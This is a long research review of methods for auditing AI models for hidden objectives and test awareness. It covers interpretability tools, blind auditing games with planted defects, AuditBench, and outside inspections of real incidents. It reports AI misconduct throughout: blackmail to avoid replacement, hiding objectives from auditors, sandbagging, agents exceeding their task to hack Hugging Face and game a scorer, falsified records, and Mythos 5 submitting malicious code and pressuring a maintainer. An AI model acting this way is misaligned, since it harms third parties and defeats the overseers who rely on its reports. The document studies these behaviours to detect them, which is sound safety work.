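Cost limits how much an auditor can examine. Describing every token of a 1,000-token job application at a single layer would produce up to 500,000 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, a length that many AI agents' transcripts exceed.

### Test recognition that a model does not state

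Anthropic used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned its suspicion unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

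Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and had another model check whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one did. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus 4.6 never stated any suspicion. It stated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

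The researchers chose 5% because the method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from real programming sessions at Anthropic. Both were conversations about designing tests. With only 50 transcripts, though, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so results just above 5% mean little. The method also magnifies rare mistakes, because it flags a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the mistakes were independent, the method would flag 4.9% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing.

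The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. Even tokens right next to the statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper to use, and its output is only a list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here, each entry gives the change in one number at the final layer for a very small change in one number at the layer under study. The researchers prepare the lens as follows:

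1. They run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. For each layer, they compute the Jacobian from the activation at one token to the final-layer activation at that token and at every later one.
3. They average all these tables into a single matrix per layer, J.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, U, which turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

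scores = U × norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. Each row of UJ is the lens vector for one token, meaning the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because the gradients from a single text would mostly reflect what the model was about to write there.

The highest-scoring tokens can reveal steps that the model doesn't write down. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

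They also applied the lens to a blackmail scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 tokens like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

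| | Unaltered model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The difference in blackmail rates is too large to be due to chance. A developer that had tested only the unaltered model would have reported no blackmail in 180 runs. But the model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test only partly explains its good behaviour.

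The result depends on what the removed directions represent, and single words can be ambiguous. In other transcripts, "fake" appeared both when a model was inventing a software bug to report and when it correctly identified search results as a trick. Removing the directions for "fake", "sham" and "experiment" may therefore have weakened the model's general ability to spot deception as well as its recognition of tests.

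Because the lens reduces everything to single tokens, it also splits a concept such as "prompt injection" into separate words, and it doesn't show how words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward improvement on the logit lens, an older method that leaves out J. The review also notes that the lens identifies the variables a model is using but reveals little about how the model computes them.

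The most serious limit for an auditor, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the lens works best on deliberate, multi-step reasoning, while much of what a model does is automatic and leaves no trace in it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, for instance, it used the correct tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. They warn that a "sufficiently practiced" harmful behaviour might likewise not appear in the lens. The Calder preference could easily be such a behaviour, since the model learned it from a large number of past decisions and may apply it as automatically as it applies grammar.

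### Checking a reading without knowing the true answer

Auditors cannot directly observe whether a model took a prompt for a test, so they have to check these readings indirectly. One approach is to change something that should make the internal state more or less likely, and see whether the reading changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by comparing tests with real use, steering the model towards or away from activations associated with being tested, and rewriting test prompts to look more natural. For example, they turned an exam question about an unknown chemical into a message from someone who had just made it in the lab.

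Measured awareness was higher on tests than in ordinary use and moved in the same direction as the steering. After rewriting, it was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise. These checks support comparisons between conditions but don't give the numbers an absolute meaning. A reading of 20%, for example, does not mean that the model suspected a test in 20% of cases.

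An auditor can also test a description by editing it. In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the description included something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public service.

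Comparing interpretability tools can expose an overconfident interpretation. Both Anthropic teams examined cases in which Opus 4.6 received a wrong result from a tool and silently replaced it with the right one. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result arrived. Gurnee and colleagues trace the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, although its early appearance could suggest a plan.

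The most demanding check is to build a model that visibly labels its own internal state. Donnelly and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They prepared the tools on the model as it was before this training, so that none could learn what the symbol meant.

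| Tool | Median AUROC across four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Best of 22 Jacobian lens measures | 0.72 |
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.66 |
| Best activation oracle setting | 0.63 |

None of the three tools is reliable enough to judge a single transcript, and picking the best version of each after seeing the results somewhat inflates the figures. On one set of prompts, all three performed close to chance. The study did not include NLAs.

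The label is imperfect, which may explain some of the poor results. When told it was not being tested, the model used the symbol on fewer than 1% of prompts in every set where the researchers tried this, so the symbol does track the idea of a test. But without such a hint, the model used it on 99.7% of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam and only 5% of prompts from a standard set of harmful requests. The original model had voiced suspicion about the purpose of 14% of those requests, so the symbol probably misses some kinds of test recognition.

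A result from the same study shows why a tool can pass the indirect checks and still fail on individual cases. Steering the model along a direction that contrasts tests with real use raised the symbol's rate on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. The direction clearly influenced whether the model treated a prompt as a test. But when Donnelly and colleagues used the same direction as a probe, its median AUROC was 0.49, about chance, so it could not identify which prompts the model had treated as tests.

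## Blind trials of auditors on models with planted defects

A tool that reads activations fairly well may still not lead an auditor to the right conclusion about a model. Researchers test the whole process with blind trials like the UK sandbagging contest, in which a red team plants a secret fault and a blue team tries to find it. The blue team in that contest knew it was looking for hidden abilities, but in most of the trials below, the auditors began with very little idea of what might be wrong.

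### The 2025 game at Anthropic

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The red team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. A reward model is an AI system that scores another model's answers during training, in imitation of human judgement. The red team planted the objective in three steps:

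1. It trained the model on invented documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models. One bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate.
2. It trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.
3. It trained the model to conceal all this, partly by using prompts designed to make it confess.

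The finished model also exploited the five biases from the second step that it had not been trained to exploit, and new ones described during a conversation. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective and not just 47 separate behaviours.

Four blue teams had about a day to look for anything concerning. They then had up to two more days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them. The times below show how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the biases.

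| Team | What it received | Hours of work | Person-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Won |
| 2 | Parameters, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Won |
| 3 | Parameters, training data | 6 | 10 | Won |
| 4 | Outputs only | 14 or more | 70 or more | Lost |

All three winning teams found the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in one part of the training data. On Team 1, one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features became active. One of these features responded to text about biases in reward models. Team 2 collected the model's odd habits, such as recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer. When the team gave the model a list of these habits, the eighth most active feature was the one for reward-model bias.

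Team 3 could have examined the model's activations by methods other than SAEs, but it used only outputs and training data. It wrote the start of the model's replies as a fake private note about what the model should remember not to mention, then let the model continue. The hundreds of completions included references to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when a search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the relevant training documents by chance.

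Team 4 found less than 15% of the behaviours and never identified their cause. It had neither internal access to the model nor the training data. The training data seems to have made the difference, because Team 3 won without reading any activations. The data would have let Team 4 rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained the model to have each habit. The comparison is uneven, though, because Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and had a day less for the second part.

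The value of the SAEs is uncertain too. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, reports that Team 1 could have found the documents with an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence. But when the researchers searched this way with a recipe for a chocolate omelette, they got only more recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model bias, and turning these on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

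Researchers also stress-test auditing methods by training models to resist them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that two output-only methods that had worked on the original model failed on an open copy trained this way.

### AuditBench

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*, since an agent can start each investigation with no memory of earlier ones. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some versions favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only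 positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. The weaker one trained the models on examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with these options gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

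The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in 12 of the 13 set-ups, use one other tool. It then submitted up to ten guesses, and an investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. Sixteen runs for each combination of model and set-up made 11,648 investigations.

In March 2026 the researchers reported a success rate of about 37% for chat alone and above 50% for the best tools. Sheshadri and colleagues later revised the figures slightly:

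| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, and batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and batches of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the audited model's outputs, although they require more freedom than most online services allow. Another AI model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time for them. Without these inputs, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

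Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly on the easier models. On models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger protection, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

The largest gain was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the March results, activation oracles raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88%. In the revised results, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two output-only tools, so it did not need the activations to find this behaviour.

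The agent found the model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it was planted. It did so by having the model write user messages. Some of these came from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of testing how the model treated such users. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour.

The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stronger protection. The average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar pattern for a newer method that analyses the changes fine-tuning made to a model. The method did much better than earlier ones on the models trained on documents but hardly improved on the baseline for those trained on conversations. This is discouraging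 for a case like Calder, because the screening model learned its preference from examples and no document describes that preference. But nobody trained it to hide the preference.

### Why good evidence does not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence, regardless of whether the agent reached the right answer. Some tools produced good evidence but barely improved the agent's results, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap".

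Part of the problem was that the agent often ignored its tools. It never asked the model to continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could. Other tools distracted it. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them.

The agent also misinterpreted good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE features pointed to the format of inputs and outputs in programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The agent read summaries that described this directly but concluded that the model was sycophantic.

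Evidence can also get lost when an auditor combines many results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's own audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. An experienced human auditor, working with an automated agent, correctly classified all five within two hours.

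The agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two did not, and those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. The human auditor caught them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An audit report that gives only averages could therefore omit clear evidence that the auditor had already collected.

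### Finding the cause without the training data

The winning teams in the 2025 game depended on invented documents that explained the model's fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the cause in the same model without those documents, using an NLA, the tool that describes activations in words. They trained the NLA on generic text that excluded the documents, but it started as a copy of the suspect model, so building it required the model's parameters.

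The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

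This is the best evidence so far that internal access can reveal the cause of a fault when the training data is unavailable. But the researchers had some help choosing which layer to apply the NLA to, because earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs for a later layer described some of the individual habits but did not mention reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, and training an NLA for each takes a lot of compute.

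Most runs also failed. At a 13% success rate, ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of at least one success, but the auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

The agent sometimes did worse with access to more training data. When it had only the part that contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". With all the data, it mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where it expected the fault to be.

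In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe their own faults. They trained a small set of extra parameters on hundreds of Llama models with known habits, so that adding these parameters to a model would make it report its habits when asked. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with this method, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used internals. But the best output-only tool reaches 58.0% in the revised AuditBench results, so the lead may be very small.

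With the addition, the open copy of the 2025 model disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, up from two, but its answers never revealed the goal behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models.

### What a clean report is worth

These success rates help show how much a report of "no defect found" should reassure anyone. Suppose 10% of models have a serious hidden defect, and an audit finds half of the defects and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are defective. The audit catches 50 of them and gives the other 950 models a clean report. Since 50 of those 950 are defective, a clean report lowers the probability that a model is defective from 10% to 5.3%.

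In general:

P(defect given a clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the suspicion before the audit, d is the share of defects the audit finds, and f is the share of sound models it wrongly flags. With p at 10% and no false alarms:

| Share of defects found | Suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 91% | 1.0% |

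The 13% row roughly matches the NLA trial, the 22% row matches the average on the hardest AuditBench models, and the 58% row matches the best AuditBench tool. These figures are probably too optimistic for a real audit. The AuditBench agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour. It could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right, whereas a real auditor who reported ten suspected defects in every model would never issue a clean report.

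A second clean report from an independent method that also finds half of all defects would lower the estimated probability of a defect to 2.7%. Repeating the same method may add much less evidence, because it could miss the same defects again. Even different methods may miss the same defects, since almost every tool performed poorly on the hardest AuditBench models.

False alarms make both clean reports and flags less informative. If the audit also flagged 20% of sound models, a model with a clean report would have a 6.5% chance of being defective. The audit would flag 230 of the 1,000 models, and only 50 of them (22%) would be defective.

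AuditBench can't measure false alarms because all its models have planted behaviours. In the sabotage trial, the auditor cleared both harmless models and caught all three saboteurs. But with so few models, at 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% and the detection rate as low as 37%. In the UK contest, the blue team at first suspected all three harmless models.

Shenoy and colleagues provide one of the few measured false-alarm rates. With their addition, the two sandbagging models from the UK contest described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses. Comparable AuditBench models, which were not sandbagging, gave such descriptions in 15.8% of responses. A single such description therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

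### Do planted defects resemble accidental ones?

The calculation is useful only if auditors find real defects about as often as planted ones, and planted defects may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small part of its internal representations, often in ways that are easy to interpret. A fault that develops gradually from millions of examples may leave a less obvious trace. The 2025 game also gave three teams documents that spelled out the model's biases, and a real developer is unlikely to have such documents.

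In other respects, planted defects may be harder to find than accidental ones. The researchers trained both the 2025 model and the AuditBench models to resist questioning, but many accidental faults would show up if an auditor asked the right question, because the model hasn't been trained to hide them.

Planting a defect can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small Gemma models that other researchers had trained to follow secret rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' score for general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their score for natural-looking reasoning, which measures how hard it is to tell their reasoning from the original model's, had fallen to 46.7%.

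When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, both scores improved significantly. The logit lens, an older method related to the Jacobian lens, also tended to become more useful for finding the secret rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Trials on damaged models may therefore underestimate how well some tools work. But planting a defect can leave unnatural traces in the activations that make the defect easier to detect, so no single correction would make the results realistic.

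To limit the damage, they suggest blending the altered model with the original:

blended parameters = (1 − q) × original + q × altered

A smaller q preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour.

The main argument for planted defects is that researchers know the right answer and can grade the auditors. Accidental defects rarely allow this, although the discovery of the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies confirmed what the NLA had suggested. Planted defects can also imitate plausible accidents. For example, developers train models to score well with imperfect reward models, so a model could learn to exploit the reward models' errors without anyone intending it.

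Some evidence suggests that a method can work on both kinds. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up more easily. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviours.

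Kane and colleagues then tried it on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Nobody is known to have planted this fault. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger it, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on each of the three behaviours in turn and divided the behaviour's strength when only 5% of the trainable parameters could change by its strength when all of them could. The ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two.

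An auditor could use this method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but would still have to suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. The researchers did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit, so its success rate there is unknown.

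## What outside inspectors of frontier developers were shown and found

Outsiders who examine a leading developer's real models usually see only what the company agrees to show them. They also have no known fault to check their findings against, unlike in the blind trials, where somebody had planted one. Four inquiries published between May and October 2026 differed in the access the inspectors had. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, carried out two of them and led a third with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out the fourth after an incident in its own tests.

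| Subject | Access | Time | Limits on disclosure | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models at four companies | Models, raw written reasoning, company information | Covered February and March 2026 | Companies approved the use of non-public evidence | How much the written reasoning left out |
| Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | A "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic could veto or redact | Whether Anthropic's methods would detect a more dangerous model |
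| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts and a message archive | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information | How training produced the behaviour |
| AISI's own incident | Full transcripts, raw reasoning, models to rerun | Three months from incident to findings | Few people could read unredacted transcripts | Whether newer models behave better or just recognise tests |

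### Internal models at four companies

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and described how their staff used them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest of the announcement, METR could read the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for some weeks to test its monitoring software.

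METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

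Most of the evidence about agents' motives came from incidents that METR collected from system cards, private company reports and its own tests. METR rated each incident for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it tried to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took an egregious step to gain long-term power.

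These incidents show that agents behave this way, but not how often, because METR could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed. In some apparently successful runs on METR's long tasks, the agent had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation, so an evaluator who recorded only the scores would have overestimated what the model could do.

METR thought that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies told it that none of their most capable models had an architecture that allowed long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. An outsider could hardly have established this from outputs. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. That is weaker evidence, since training errors at Google and Anthropic had affected written reasoning unintentionally.

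The *Progress Report* does not list activations among METR's evidence. Activations could have helped answer the open question of what the models work out without writing it down. The architecture rules out long chains of unwritten reasoning but not short ones, and deciding to misreport a result may take only a short chain. Activations would have added little to the finding that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment, because that finding depended on the agents' skills and the companies' ability to investigate.

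### A review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Its section on misalignment divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Both are claims that a hidden property is absent, the hardest kind to establish. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities and might recognise tests more often than it believes.

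Three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments, but none of their conclusions.

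The inspectors' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. However, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

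The reason for the low rating matters because capabilities are growing quickly. If a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, the argument has to be made again for each more capable successor. The rating for July's models is therefore weak evidence about the models that Anthropic will release next year.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, even a careful reader of the public version alone would have trusted the monitoring too much.

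The reviewers could not take their own measurements because they were given a document without access to the model. Anthropic studies its models' activations, but a reviewer who reads an account of that work cannot choose a different layer, try another tool or check the examples the company left out. Access to activations would have let the reviewers test individual claims, such as how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. That access probably would not have let them rule out misalignment, given how many planted defects auditors missed in the blind trials.

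Anthropic has since changed its terms. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October the company began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave them company computers and office space, and can no longer veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues started work under the earlier terms.

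Wider access can help reviewers find more, as in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

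### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents but not to admit outside investigators, so an independent inquiry depended on OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their access in unusual detail.

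The team originally planned to spend two days on site. After it noted gaps in the data in drafts of its report, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, it received an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used a particular message board, whether or not they had taken part in the attack. This set was a significant improvement, because selecting transcripts for signs of an attack makes attacking look almost universal.

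OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out three questions that METR had proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

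The team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the team examined, but as far as the team could tell, these falsifications were all small tests.

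Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team could not query HPIM. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just taken part in a large attack, but it meant the investigators could not change one detail of the situation and see whether the agents still attacked.

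It also meant that they could not measure HPIM's activations, which might have let them test a finding about the agents' motives for falsifying records. In the cases the team saw, the agents wrote only about deceiving the automated scorer, never people. Someone with access to the model could rerun the saved transcripts through it and look for signs that its activations also represented human readers. Even a clear result would not explain how the model had become so willing to join in. One researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might be part of the explanation. Checking this would have required training records, and the question was out of scope.

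The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, because most were very long and many ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, with about $400,000 worth of free usage from OpenAI. The model made mistakes, sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and played down deceptive behaviour. Since copies of the same model had joined the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They checked samples by hand but had to accept much of its analysis, so their conclusions about what the agents did not do are less certain than those about what the agents did.

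OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. Citing intellectual property, it limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the team's private report. The team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

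The inspectors took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admitted that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive findings.

### AISI's replay of its own incident

AISI ran the test in which its incident occurred, so it could see what had happened without a company's permission. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking challenge. The agents had internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code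 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. It might therefore have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident:

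1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the researchers produced such a summary here.
2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another system without internet access simulated the responses of its tools, so nothing it did could reach anyone.
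4. They also gave the model the same summary and asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition clearly helped, although with so few runs the true attack rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

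If a lack of information had caused the attack, supplying the information in the replay should have stopped it. The replay is therefore good evidence that an honest mistake does not fully explain the attack. Auditors could not have learned this from the original transcript, because the false belief and the attack appeared together there.

Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven tested often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

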